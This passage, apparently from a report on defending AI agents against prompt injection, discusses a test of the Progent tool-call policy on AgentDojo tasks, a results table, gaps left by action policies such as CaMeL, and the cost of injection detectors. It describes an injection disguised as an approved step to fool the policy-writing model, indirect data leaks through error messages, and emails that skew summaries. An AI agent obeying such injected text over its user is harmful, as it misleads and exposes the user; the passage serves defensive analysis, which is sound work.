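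Narisetty and colleagues complain that developers have tested most such systems only on fixed attacks, the same practice that made detectors look strong. They therefore ran their own test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Because a language model writes these rules and can widen them during a task, that model is an obvious target. The adapted injection presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already approved step, so that this model would permit it. The agent was the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Apart from the last row, the figures are end-to-end success rates, averaged over three runs:

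| AgentDojo tasks | No policy, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues admit that their adapted attack is a weak test. It used one handwritten template and no search, and its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They don't report how often the template succeeded without Progent, so we can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this principle, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

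Even a policy that works perfectly leaves several kinds of attack open. If the user has asked the assistant to add meeting requests to her calendar, an email has to be able to trigger an action. The system can ask her to confirm each one, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. The labels are wrong if she pastes in a stranger's text as if it were her own. The CaMeL paper also describes two ways to leak information from the system indirectly, one of which uses error messages. An attacker may also be able to reach the goal using only actions that the policy allows.

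Action policies don't cover harm done by text alone, which CaMeL explicitly excludes from its scope. The gardening club's email can still add praise for tomatoes to a summary, and a dishonest supplier's email could make the summary misrepresent a contract. Neither attack involves a tool call or a secret that an output filter could find. A detector could catch some of these injections.

A detector used alongside an action policy would have less harm left to prevent. Suppose the policy stops 80% of the harm and detector A stops 27% of the rest. Detector A now prevents about 5% of the original harm instead of 27%, but it raises as many false alarms as before. Blocking flagged texts would be justified only if the average injection did about 1,850 times as much harm as a false alarm, up from 370. An operator could reduce the harm of each false alarm by letting the assistant read flagged emails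 but leaving them out of its summary, with a note telling the user to read them herself.
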